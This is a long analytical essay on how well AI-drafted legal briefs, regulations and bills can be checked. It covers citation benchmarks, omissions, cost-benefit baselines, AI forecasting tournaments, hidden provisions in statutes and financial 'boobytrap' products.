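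The models had a harder job in *Who Checks the Citations?* because they had to find the sources themselves. GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misdescribed cases, but only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of decisions often lack the official page numbers. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. For Anthropic's Claude Code, running the newer Opus 4.8 model, that figure was 76%, but it found only 63% of the errors. A person has to look into every flag, and a larger share would be false alarms in an ordinary brief, because the test excerpts contained unusually many errors.

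### What the text leaves out

The errors discussed so far are all in the text itself. Williams (2026), who works at a New York appeals court, calls these errors of commission in *From Process to Evidence* and contrasts them with errors of omission, such as a missing precedent or important fact. He points out that a draft doesn't show what is missing from it. He concludes that a reviewer can find omissions only by redoing the work, and that reviewing the output cannot be enough, "even in principle".

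A New York judge has complained about AI-written filings that ignore appeals court decisions he must follow. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes left out good arguments made in earlier filings or conceded points the client had no need to give up. The briefs otherwise read like ordinary legal writing, so only a lawyer who knew the case would notice.

Williams is right that rereading a draft won't reveal a precedent that it fails to mention. But finding an omission doesn't always require redoing the work, because the law sometimes lists what must be there. If a statute requires an agency to publish an early notice before it proposes a rule, a reviewer can ask for the notice without rewriting the rule. A reviewer can also learn that a cited case is no longer good law by using a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a decision. Williams's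 argument is strongest for a precedent that matters for a reason nobody has listed, because looking for it means repeating much of the research, though not the writing.

Agencies could respond by not using AI for such questions. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, an essay by Jordan Ascher of the policy group Governing for Impact, proposes that they "should not elicit or use LLM outputs when verification is impracticable". He considers verification impracticable when checking the answer would take about as much effort as doing the analysis, or more. An agency lawyer can check an AI model's answer that a rule complies with one decision by reading that decision. To check an answer that the rule complies with all relevant precedent, the lawyer would have to find and read all of it.

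Ascher is unsure about summaries of public comments. To be certain that an AI summary left nothing out, staff would have to read the comments themselves, and there can be thousands of significant ones. He suggests that agencies could test the software on past rulemakings, where staff have already done the reading, or check its summary for a sample of comments they consider significant. A good result would show that the software seldom misses much, but it could still have missed something this time.

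A strict reading of the principle would also rule out some useful searches. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI model for precedents that conflict with a draft rule, and it names three. The lawyer can read them in an afternoon, and if one does conflict with the rule, the search was worth doing. The danger is treating an empty list as proof that the rule is lawful.

### Careful review

To apply Ascher's principle, or to decide how many hours to spend on a check, a lawyer needs to know how well checking works. Williams looked for this information in the rules, policies, bar association reports and training materials that govern AI in New York's courts. Since June 2026 the state has offered its judges a model rule that requires anyone filing an AI-assisted document to "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated material. The signature on the filing certifies that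 the review took place.

Williams wanted three figures for each kind of legal task: how often AI tools fail, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them before they do harm. He found that the documents repeatedly call for this evidence but do not contain it. The state bar association acknowledges that no independent benchmarks are available. In a guide, a bar association tells legal aid organizations to determine their own error rates, although they have few people to spare. Williams argues that the institutions prescribe procedures such as training, checklists and sign-offs in place of evidence.

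The lack of evidence affects how much lawyers have to check. The American Bar Association lets them check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying" on a tool. Without such tests, a lawyer has to check everything or accept a risk of unknown size, and checking everything can use up the time that AI saved.

Williams contrasts this with electronic discovery, where software searches a large collection for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Lawyers can read a random sample of the collection, count the relevant documents the software missed, and report the miss rate to the court. Judges have accepted such evidence for more than a decade. Sampling works here because the collection is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the court accepts a low error rate. By contrast, nobody has a fixed collection of everything a brief should have mentioned, and a single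 invented case in a brief can bring sanctions, however rare such cases are.

This evidence shows that New York's institutions rely on careful review without knowing how well it works, not that such review fails. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case that Williams gives as an example, a lawyer filed invented citations even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. The lawyer may have checked badly or hardly checked at all. The benchmarks for citation checking measure software, not people, but *Who Checks the Citations?* gives some indication of how well people check. Its AI checker found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in appeal briefs filed before 2022.

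The new court rules also concentrate on the easier checks. New York's model rule is about fabricated material. Another rule, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A brief could satisfy both rules and still omit the decision that settles the case. Lawyers have an older ethical duty to tell the court about controlling decisions against them, but only those they know of.

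### A deletion that brings a stricter law into force

A text can also cite everything correctly but have an unexpected effect because of how it interacts with other laws. Regulation Z contains the detailed federal rules under the Truth in Lending Act. One short provision, 12 CFR 1026.36(d)(1), bars lenders from tying a loan officer's pay to the interest rate or other terms of the loan. Otherwise an officer could earn more by steering a borrower into a more expensive mortgage. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced that it was considering repealing the provision. Mike Silver worked at the CFPB for more than 12 years and helped write the 2013 rule that contains the provision. In *AI for Federal Rulemaking*, he explains why repealing it would be harder than it looks.

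Drafting the repeal takes one sentence, and a reviewer can confirm in a minute that the provision exists and that the sentence deletes the right one. But a repeal meant to relieve lenders could leave them worse off. The CFPB's provision carries out part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, in which Congress put its own restriction on loan officers' pay. If the CFPB repealed the provision, the statute would apply automatically, and Silver calls it "far more onerous than the rule".

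A reader could not tell this from the sentence that deletes the provision. A specialist would know it, though, and an AI model could probably name the statute the provision carries out if asked. The hard work comes afterwards, when somebody has to compare the statute with the rule, work out which pay arrangements the rule allows and the statute does not, and decide whether to amend the provision instead of deleting it. The agency then has to explain its choice to the public.

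The repeal might well still be lawful, since an agency may decide to leave a matter to the statute. But if the CFPB justified it as relief for lenders and never mentioned the statute, a court could find that the agency had failed to consider something important. Whether the repeal is lawful would then depend on the agency's explanation as well as the sentence that deletes the provision.

Silver was responding to a presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. DOGE estimated that revoking a section of federal regulation, including the whole rulemaking process, takes 36 hours of staff time without AI and 2.4 hours with its AI tool. Writing the loan officer rule took seven lawyers and economists more than a year of nearly full-time work, or more than 10,000 hours. Silver grants that a much smaller team could write the repeal, but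 even a tenth of the effort would be about 28 times DOGE's estimate for work without AI. His rule was unusually complicated, and many sections of federal regulation would be simpler to remove, but someone has to look into the surrounding law to find out which ones.

### One decisive defect

Judging whether a court would find a text lawful is partly prediction. In April 2025 the president directed agencies to repeal regulations that are unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions, and the administration encouraged them to skip public comment where a rule was unlawful on its face. Silver objects that deciding which regulations are unlawful takes "subjective legal judgment", which agencies should have to test through the usual process. Checking the citations doesn't settle the question either, because accurate citations don't guarantee that a court will agree, and the side that filed the invented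 quotations in *Leiske v. Kidd* won its fee dispute.

Someone who wants to stop a rule doesn't have to answer all five questions, because one sufficiently serious defect is enough. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule against deceptive practices in car sales because the agency had not issued an advance notice before proposing it. The challengers did not have to show that the rule clashed with other laws or would do more harm than good. Judges also have less to check, because they mostly rule on the objections that the parties raise and don't look for others.

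On this view, long AI-drafted rules could be easier to attack than short ones. If each of 100 provisions independently had a 1% chance of containing a serious defect, the chance that the rule contained at least one would be 63%. A challenger with good software might find a defect, but that would not always defeat the rule, because a court can sometimes strike down the defective provision and leave the rest in force. A missed procedural step is more damaging because it can invalidate the whole rule.

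The view is a good answer to anyone who thinks a court must examine every line of a rule before blocking it. It is less useful to people who need to know that a text is lawful, such as the agency lawyer who has to approve it or the company deciding whether to spend money on complying. If a challenge fails, they learn only that those particular objections failed. The FTC's own lawyers presumably reviewed the car sales rule before the agency issued it, and either missed the problem or thought the law did not require the notice.

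A defect also has to matter to someone willing to sue. Lenders would be the natural challengers of a repeal that put them under a stricter statute, but those that had wanted the provision gone might welcome the repeal until they learned that the stricter statute now applied.

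## Checking what a policy will do

A policy's effects are harder to check than its legality. A reviewer can read every source that a draft cites and every statute that it involves, but can't observe its effects because they haven't happened yet. Any lenders that welcomed the loan officer repeal, for example, would be wrong about its effects, not its legality.

A policy's effects can take years to appear, and by then hardly anyone is checking for them. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations*, the office had reviewed 190 rules since 1981 that were expected to cost or benefit businesses or state and local governments by more than $100 million a year. As far as it knew, nobody had gone back to most of them to find out whether they had worked.

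Even then, nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. In November 2000 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a rule to prevent injuries such as strained backs and wrists. OSHA predicted that ten years of compliance would cut these injuries from 647,344 to 517,344 a year. Congress and the president repealed the rule in March 2001, before it took effect, and by 2003 the number had fallen to 435,180. If the rule had survived, the same decline would have made it look far more effective than OSHA had predicted. The Office of Management and Budget suggests that employers already had strong reasons to prevent injuries, such as compensation costs. OSHA also changed how employers record injuries in 2002, which may explain part of the decline.

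People also adapt to rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected railroads to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives within ten years to meet an emissions standard. According to *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), they rebuilt only 6%, perhaps because they preferred to delay the expensive work and accept higher running costs. Some paper mills that faced limits on pollution from bleaching made less bleached paper instead of installing all the equipment the EPA had expected.

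Reviewers who agree on every number can still disagree about the policy. For example, they may disagree about whether preventing warehouse injuries is worth higher prices for everyone who shops online.

### How a regulatory impact analysis works

Since 1981, presidents have required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of important rules before issuing them. Each agency publishes the result as a regulatory impact analysis. Suppose an agency wants factories to fit guards to a type of cutting machine.

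The agency begins with a *baseline*, its estimate of what would happen without the rule. The machines injure 1,000 workers a year, and the agency assumes this would continue for the next ten years.

It then estimates that factories would initially spend $100 million on guards. A fuller analysis would add the costs of maintenance, training and any slowdown in work.

The agency estimates that guards would prevent 20% of the injuries, or 200 a year. It values each prevented injury at $80,000, counting medical bills, lost work and what people would pay to avoid the pain. The benefits come to $16 million a year.

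The agency also has to *discount* future benefits, because people usually value money now more than the same amount later. At a yearly discount rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth

*B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

today. At 3%, ten years of prevented injuries are worth $136 million, which is $36 million more than the guards cost. The rate matters most when benefits come late. A benefit of $100 million in 30 years is worth $41 million today at 3% but only $13 million at 7%, and US agencies have traditionally used both rates.

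Finally, the agency tests how uncertain the result is by trying discount rates of 3% and 7% and values of $75,000 to $85,000 per injury. The benefits exceed the costs in every combination, by between $5 million and $45 million, so the rule looks safe to adopt.

But the agency has not varied its baseline, the number of injuries it expects without the guards. If injuries were already declining, the guards would prevent fewer of them at the same cost.

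| Yearly injuries without the rule | Benefits, discounted at 3% | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 1,000 | $136 million | $100 million | +$36 million |
| Start at 1,000 and fall 5% a year | $111 million | $100 million | +$11 million |
| Start at 1,000 and fall 10% a year | $91 million | $100 million | −$9 million |

The rule's benefits no longer exceed its costs if injuries would have fallen by about 7.6% a year without it. An analyst who thinks that a recent decline was temporary can write up the first row, and one who thinks it will last can write up the third, citing the same injury records. A reviewer could redo every sum and open every source in either document without finding a mistake. To choose between them, the reviewer has to know why injuries fell and whether the cause will last, which might require visiting factories. An AI system could draft either version in minutes,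 with an equally confident defense of its baseline.

Some doubtful baselines cannot reverse a result. The Office of Management and Budget estimated the benefits of a 1993 airbag rule at $4 billion a year and the costs at $3 billion, assuming that carmakers would have supplied half of the airbags anyway. If they would have supplied none, both figures double and the benefits still exceed the costs. A reviewer with little time should therefore look for assumptions that affect only the benefits or only the costs, as the injury trend does.

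An honest range of estimates can also be too wide to help a reviewer much. In 1997 the EPA estimated that stricter standards for ozone and fine particles would bring benefits of $20 billion to $120 billion a year and cost $10 billion to $22 billion. The net result could be anything from a loss of $2 billion a year to a gain of $110 billion.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared the predicted and actual costs of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The predictions were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. In the published version, which covers 28 rules, the predictions were too high for 14 and too low for 3.

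When a rule costs less than predicted, it has often achieved less than predicted too. For EPA and OSHA rules, estimates of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were often accurate, and the wrong ones were too low about as often as too high. Estimates of the total cost were often too high because the agencies had misjudged how much pollution the rules would remove. Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 100,000 tons at $500 a ton, and it removes only 60,000. The rule costs $30 million instead of $50 million, but only because it removed less pollution, so the agency probably overestimated its benefits as well.

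Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules to learn why predictions go wrong. They found that for 10 of the 13 rules, companies complied differently than the agency had expected. The most common causes of error were a wrong baseline, which affected eight rules, and a failure to allow for new technology, which affected six. Researchers tend to study rules for which data exist, and at least ten of the 28 studies concern a single program, in which power plants traded permits to emit sulfur dioxide. Few of the studies could estimate a rule's total cost.

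Some predictions held up. The few estimates of the sulfur dioxide program's total cost were not far from the EPA's, even though power plants often cut their emissions in unexpected ways. So a predicted total can be roughly right even when the reasoning behind it is partly wrong.

A good reviewer could have questioned some of the mistakes before the rules took effect. When the EPA analyzed a requirement to blend ethanol into gasoline, it used a single forecast, in which a gallon of gasoline would cost nearly twice as much as a gallon of ethanol in 2022. The two prices stayed fairly close. A reviewer could have asked what the rule would cost if the gap was smaller, without knowing that it would be. The EPA's analysis of a limit on arsenic in drinking water left out an iron-based filter that was still in pilot research, and many water systems later used it. A reviewer who knew the industry could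 have asked about the filter, but could not have known how many systems would buy it.

Companies have a strong reason to object when an agency underestimates their costs and much less reason when it overestimates them, so public comment is more likely to correct underestimates. Fraas and colleagues describe why agencies may also be tempted to skew estimates in either direction. Low cost estimates make a rule look better, while high ones can protect the agency in court by making it harder for challengers to argue that it ignored the burden on industry. The studies could not show whether such motives had affected the estimates.

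### Whether drafters can foresee more than reviewers

The people who wrote these rules were also wrong about the effects, though they had more time and data than any outside reviewer. One could conclude that consequences are hard for everyone to predict. On this view, AI makes it easier to write down guesses, but checking a policy is no harder than drafting one known to be good, because that drafting includes the checking.

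This is mostly right for an agency that honestly wants a good rule. The agency and its reviewers face the same uncertainty, and a reviewer who finds a better estimate helps the agency do its work. But the drafter still has some advantages.

A drafter can choose a policy whose effects are easier to predict, while a reviewer has to predict the effects of whatever policy they receive. For example, an agency that issues a fixed number of pollution permits knows roughly how much pollution there will be if it enforces the limit, even if it can't predict which plants will cut back. An agency can also try a rule in one region first.

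An agency can also issue a rule without knowing that it will work. Its reasons have to hold up under review, and a plausible forecast may be enough for that.

The drafter also knows which other analyses it ran. If an analysis rests on five disputed assumptions and each has three defensible values, there are 243 possible versions. Running them all used to take an economist weeks, but software can do it in an afternoon. An agency that has already decided on its rule could publish the version that makes the rule look best, and each assumption would look reasonable on its own. The agency can have this advantage even if it can't predict the rule's effects any better than anyone else.

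Reviewers could remove much of this advantage if they had the agency's data and calculations. They could run the 243 versions and see whether the rule passes in 230 of them or in 12. That would show how much the result depends on the agency's choices, though not which version is true. If they had only a finished PDF, they would first have to reconstruct the model.

Checking gets easier once a rule is in force, because its effects can be measured. Every administration since Jimmy Carter's has urged agencies to review their existing rules, but agencies seldom compare the actual costs and benefits with the predictions. Fraas and colleagues recommend that agencies decide what to measure, and how, when they adopt a rule. Otherwise researchers can study only the rules for which somebody happened to collect the right data. The plan could also record the baseline, so that nobody can choose a more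 flattering one later.

### Better oversight or better justifications

AI might also make it easier for outsiders to find the assumptions that decide a result, as Caputo expects. His term "scrutability" means how easily an agency's overseers can understand what it did, why, and who was responsible. Overseers who can quickly query an agency's records could test its assumptions instead of "merely confirming that a paper trail exists". In the machine-guard example, a judge's clerk could ask what would make the rule fail and learn about the injury trend within minutes.

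Caputo also wants agencies to document the AI systems they use, including how they tested each system and which version they used for a decision. Courts would then defer to an agency because it had audited its AI properly, not because it claimed expertise. He considers it a separate and more speculative possibility that AI could one day verify the substance of an agency's reasoning.

In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) replies to an essay in which Caputo made a similar case. Broughel accepts that AI could make agencies more capable but doubts that it would improve their decisions. He argues that Caputo describes the government's "production function", or what it can produce with given resources, but leaves out its "objective functions", or what its officials are trying to achieve. If officials settle on a decision elsewhere and the published reasoning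 is largely a formality, better AI improves only how that reasoning is written. Broughel expects government to become more active but no more effective, unless reforms make agencies accountable for results.

In a note published with the reply, Caputo conceded that agencies might put on "scrutability theater" while changing little, and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thought AI could help create the missing incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agency decisions directly.

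Both papers argue that better tools inside agencies are not enough, but they disagree about how much outsiders can do with an agency's published reasoning if it isn't the real reasoning. The motive behind a rule matters less than Broughel implies when the question is whether the rule will work. A baseline is right or wrong regardless of why an official chose it, and a clerk who asks about the injury trend can expose a bad one without knowing the motive. Broughel's objection is stronger where the evidence allows several answers, because an agency can then pick whichever assumption suits a decision it has already made and use AI to produce a good argument for that assumption.

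Some of Broughel's own evidence suggests that the published process isn't always a formality. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 program offices, almost all reported that public comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules. But the offices were describing their own conduct, and a substantive change to a detail can leave the main decision unchanged.

Holding agencies accountable for results would also require someone to determine what their policies caused. If Congress had let the OSHA rule stand and rewarded agencies for falling injuries, OSHA would have earned a reward for a decline that in fact happened without the rule.

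### What forecasting tournaments measure

Better forecasts would help with all of this, and AI has become good at forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots compete with its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on the summer 2026 questions. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

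On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. A lead of 20 points is roughly the difference between giving the right answer 61% and giving it 50%, while a lead of 0.26 is the difference between 50.1% and 50%. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher individually than every bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), disputes this in *Not So Fast*. The company had not found that AI matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it acknowledged that its sample was small. It also pointed out that Metaculus's questions are short-term, which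 limits what they can show about AI.

The short horizon matters for policy because a typical tournament question is about the average price of gasoline next month, whereas the EPA's ethanol analysis needed a price more than a decade ahead. Tournament forecasters also predict what will happen, while policy analysts have to estimate how two futures would differ when only one of them will occur. Suppose an AI system predicts 1,000 injuries without the machine guards and 800 with them. If the agency adopts the rule and 800 workers are injured, the second prediction was right, but nobody knows whether the rule prevented 200 injuries or none.

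It is also hard to know which bots to trust on such questions. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best did. A tournament can identify good bots because the answers to its questions are known within months. A review office would have to wait years for a comparable record of predictions about the effects of regulations, and most of the bots would be obsolete by then.

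*When regulations hinder entrepreneurship, we all lose out* (Nay and Paredes, 2025) proposes a more direct use of AI, in which regulators would run many scenarios against a proposed rule to predict how people and businesses would react before finalizing it. Nay runs a company that sells AI for regulatory compliance, and the article gives no evidence of how accurate such predictions would be. They could still be useful as a list of possibilities. If a model had listed the possibility that railroads might postpone rebuilding their engines, the EPA could have asked the railroads about it, even if the model couldn't estimate how likely it was.

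For now, AI forecasting probably helps reviewers most with the inputs to an analysis, such as next year's fuel prices or whether a new filter will soon be on sale. An outside group without economists can cheaply get a second opinion on these inputs, which narrows the agency's advantage. But the agency can use the same tools, and if it knows which model its reviewers consult, it can redraft the rule until that model predicts a good outcome.

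Agencies could make the effects of some rules easier to forecast, and the forecasts easier to score. If factories in half the states, chosen at random, had to fit machine guards two years before the rest, forecasters could predict the injuries in each group, and the actual difference in injuries would show whether they had judged the effect correctly. The comparison would cover only the first two years, and an agency can't try every rule this way. For example, a national limit on a pollutant that drifts across state lines leaves no group of states unaffected for comparison.

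## Finding provisions that were meant to be missed

A *hidden provision* is a term whose effect its drafter expects reviewers to overlook, such as a favor for one company slipped into a bill. It is usually harder to find than an honest mistake, because the drafter can guess where reviewers will look and put it somewhere else. The drafter also hopes that nobody mentions it until after the vote, whereas an agency that misjudges a trend in workplace injuries would usually be glad to hear about the error before its rule takes effect.

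A reader who finds a strange clause often can't tell from the wording whether it was deliberate or a mistake. Mistakes can also do great damage. In 2015, a mistake in four words nearly brought down the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, and put health care for more than 7 million people at risk (Sanders and Schneier, 2025, *AI Will Write Complex Laws*).

### How a provision escapes notice

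Many hidden provisions look harmless where they stand, and their effect depends on something elsewhere.

Bills often amend older laws by listing changes to their wording. If a bill strikes "and" from section 14(b) and inserts "or", a reader can't tell what the change does without looking at section 14(b). If that section reserves a subsidy for firms that are locally owned and have fewer than 50 employees, the change opens it to locally owned firms of any size and to small firms owned elsewhere.

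A definition can change the meaning of a clause hundreds of pages away. Suppose page 300 of a safety bill exempts "small operators", and page 4 defines a small operator as a company with fewer than 100 employees, not counting those of its parent company. A multinational can then qualify through a subsidiary, even though each page looks reasonable on its own.

An exemption can also apply to only one party without naming it. A tax break for refineries that opened in 1987 in counties with fewer than 20,000 residents sounds like a general rule. Only someone with a list of refineries would know that it covers just one.

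A drafter can also exploit a reader's inattention by leaving a provision out. In *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, the contract lacked a common waiver of claims for indirect losses, which led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than 20 times the contract's fee. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as an example of a costly gap, not a deliberate one.

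Even a plainly worded provision can be missed if it is added late. If someone adds a clause to a long bill the night before the vote, people who studied the earlier version have only hours to find it and work out what it does. Software that compares versions can show them the new words but not necessarily their effect.

Some of these patterns are common in ordinary legislation. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) used Meta's AI model Llama 3.3 to look for ambiguities in 20 much-debated Greek laws. The model flagged 312, including circular references and exceptions broad enough to cancel the main rule. When the researchers repeated the exercise on five of the laws, the share in each category barely changed. The model therefore sorts ambiguities consistently, but it could still be wrong about what counts as a flaw.

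### Bad loans that no computer can find

A drafter can sometimes make the search practically impossible. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) showed how a seller could do this with contracts whose payments depend on large pools of loans.

A simple way to hide what a contract is worth is to tie its payout to the factors of a large number. Multiplying 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977 takes a minute or two by hand. Working back from 39,888,977 to the two factors takes much longer, and with a thousand-digit number no known method would finish on an ordinary computer in any reasonable time. A contract could print a number that long and pay out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, matched the last digit of one of its factors. Only the seller, who did the multiplication, could estimate what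 the contract was worth.

The main result concerns products that look normal, unlike this odd contract, which few people would sign. Suppose a bank has 1,000 classes of loans, with 100 loans in each. A class might be loans to borrowers in one region with similar credit scores. In 50 of the classes, every loan will default. In the rest, each loan has a 50% chance of defaulting. The bank knows which classes are bad, but buyers know only roughly how many to expect.

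The bank sorts the loans into 1,000 pools of 100, with no two loans in a pool from the same class. For each pool, it sells a product that pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 of the loans default. If the bank spreads the bad loans evenly, each pool gets five of them, and a product fails about 0.4% of the time. Buyers then hardly need to know which classes are bad. Economists have defended pooling because it protects buyers who know less than the seller.

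But the bank can also put 15 bad loans into each of 333 pools and almost none into the others. The products based on those pools then fail about 4% of the time, and expected failures across all 1,000 products rise from about 4 to about 14. If buyers still pay the price of an honest portfolio, the bank keeps the difference. Arora and colleagues call the rigged group a "boobytrap".

The bank can do this even if buyers can see which loans are in which pool. Buyers don't know which classes are bad, so they have to look for any set of classes that appears together in some set of pools more often than chance would explain. Such a cluster almost never arises by accident, so a buyer with unlimited computing power could check every set and never be fooled. A real buyer would have to search about 10^85 possible sets of 50 classes out of 1,000.

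With numbers this small, a program could still detect the rigging by counting how often each pair of classes shares a pool, because two bad classes would do so about three times as often as two ordinary ones. The theorem concerns larger portfolios with fainter patterns. A portfolio can be drawn with a dot for each class and each product, and a line wherever a product contains a loan from a class. The lines look random in an honest portfolio, but a rigged one contains a group of dots with slightly too many lines among them. Finding that group is the *planted dense subgraph* problem. Computer scientists conjecture that no efficient method can tell the rigged drawing from the honest one if the extra lines are few enough. This conjecture is unproven, and it is a more specialized assumption than that P and NP differ.

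In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove that the seller rigged the pools even after losing money. An honest seller also seems to have no simple way to prove that a portfolio contains no trap. Arora and colleagues found product designs that resist this kind of tampering, at least in their simplified setting. A buyer who insisted on one of those designs would not need to search for traps.

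Real sellers may not have needed such mathematics. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had filled a product called Abacus with particularly bad mortgages, working with an investor who was betting against it. According to a shorter version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, the buyers did not know how the bank had selected the mortgages, and they lost almost $1 billion within months. Knowing who chose the mortgages might have helped them more than any amount of computing.

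### Where the result would apply to law

The theorem would carry over to a legal text only under demanding assumptions:

- The harm comes from a combination of very many parts, none of which looks wrong alone.
- The drafter knows something about those parts that reviewers don't, as the bank knows which loans are bad.
- An honest text would be irregular enough to camouflage the planted pattern.
- Courts apply the text mechanically, even if the result is plainly not what the other side agreed to.
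- Reviewers cannot insist on a simpler text.

Most statutes fail several of these. A legislator can ask what an odd clause is for and vote against the bill if the answer is poor, whereas nobody expects a reason why a particular loan is in a particular pool. Judges can sometimes avoid an absurd result by reading a law in light of its purpose, but they have less room to do this with a payment formula.

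The closest match is a government deal that covers a large portfolio of assets. Suppose a state agrees to take over thousands of old mines from a company. The mines are grouped into packages, and the company must pay for cleanup only if more than a certain number of mines in a package turn out to be polluted. The company decides how to group the mines, and it knows which ones are probably polluted. Lawyers could read every word of the agreement without learning whether the grouping was fair. The state could protect itself by assigning mines to packages at random.

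An ordinary hidden provision usually depends on only two or three passages, so a computer can feasibly search for it. A 1,000-page bill with ten provisions on each page contains about 50 million pairs of provisions. A person who spent one minute on each pair would need 95 years, but a computer could work through them all. Doubling the length of the bill would roughly quadruple the number of pairs, which is much slower growth than in the number of ways to choose 50 loan classes. So the theorem gives little reason to think that AI can't find ordinary hidden provisions, though whether it does depends on how well it understands each pair.

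### Contracts that almost nobody opens

Hiding a provision takes no skill if nobody reads the text. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, and most who opened it read only a small part.

The figure matters because some economists and judges had argued that a few careful readers protect everyone else. If enough customers leave over a bad term, a seller that can't tell readers from non-readers has to improve the term for all of them. A well-known example of this argument assumed that a third of buyers were informed. In their 2009 working paper, Bakos and colleagues estimated the cost to sellers of offering one customer-friendly term, a promise of maintenance and support. They found that sellers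 would do better to lose every customer who read the license than to offer the term, and that this would probably hold even if 10 or 100 times as many people read the license. Sellers may still avoid harsh terms to protect their reputations, but the researchers did not test this.

Opening the license took only a click, so the obstacle was reading it. AI could do that reading for shoppers. But sellers would not have to respond until the observed rate rose 100-fold, to 10% to 20% of shoppers, and that would require AI to become a routine part of shopping.

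A single reader can do more in politics than in a shop, because a legislator who dislikes a clause can tell the whole chamber and the press, while a shopper who dislikes a license can buy something else and the seller may never learn why. But the legislator has to find the clause in time. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* recounts that the company PC Pitstop once put an offer of possible payment into its license for users who read that section and got in touch. Four months passed before somebody claimed the $1,000.

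### Two pages out of 1,037

In May 2025, members of the US House of Representatives had about eight hours to read the final version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which carried most of President Trump's domestic agenda. It reached the floor at 10:40 p.m., and the House passed it by a single vote the next morning, according to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025). The bill was 1,037 pages long, so a member who read all night would have had about 28 seconds per page.

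PolitiFact reported that a section of the bill, about 450 words long, would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that restrict AI. On June 3, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote that she had not known about the section, on pages 278 and 279, and "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there". Two days later she said she had thought she was voting on "taxes, energy, and border security", according to MeriTalk. Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, said the same about a different clause, which limited judges' power to hold people in contempt for disobeying court orders.

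The AI section was plainly worded, and no definition elsewhere in the bill changed its meaning. Democrats objected to it repeatedly during the debate, and Brendan Boyle of Pennsylvania said he had brought it up himself. The contempt clause had cleared a committee three weeks before the vote. The Times pointed out that lawmakers often blame a bill's length when they want to disown part of it. None of this suggests that the drafters expected the provisions to go unnoticed. Still, if Greene's account is right, she missed the AI section even though colleagues had complained about it aloud, and a no vote from her might have sunk the bill.

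Senators first cut the clause's ban to five years and applied it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding. On July 1 they voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Groups as different as the Teamsters union and the National Association of Evangelicals had opposed it. They had more than five weeks between the House and Senate votes to organize and persuade senators.

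Republicans looked for another way to block enforcement of state AI laws that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). By June 2026, lawmakers were proposing preemption openly. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House plan that would override state laws for a shorter time as part of a wider federal policy on AI.

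### Laws with more places to hide things

Sanders and Schneier expect AI to make laws longer and more intricate, partly because there is demand for such laws. Congress passes so few major bills that lobbyists treat each one as a rare chance to get a provision enacted. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on unclear statutes, which gives Congress a reason to settle more details itself. A legislature that distrusts the president also tends to leave less to the president's discretion. They cite a study of laws enacted between 1993 and 2014, in which major laws passed under divided government were 65% more complex than similar laws passed when one party controlled both branches.

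One assistant with a chatbot can draft detailed text on subjects as different as crop harvesting and street lighting. Lobbyists already give legislators free paragraphs that create exceptions for their clients, and the legislatures with the fewest resources borrow the most text. Sanders and Schneier think that tools for analyzing bills could find loopholes or "craft them to benefit particular private interests". A custom exemption used to require a specialist who knew both the industry and the statute. If a chatbot can do much of that work, people who could never afford a lobbyist can seek exemptions too.

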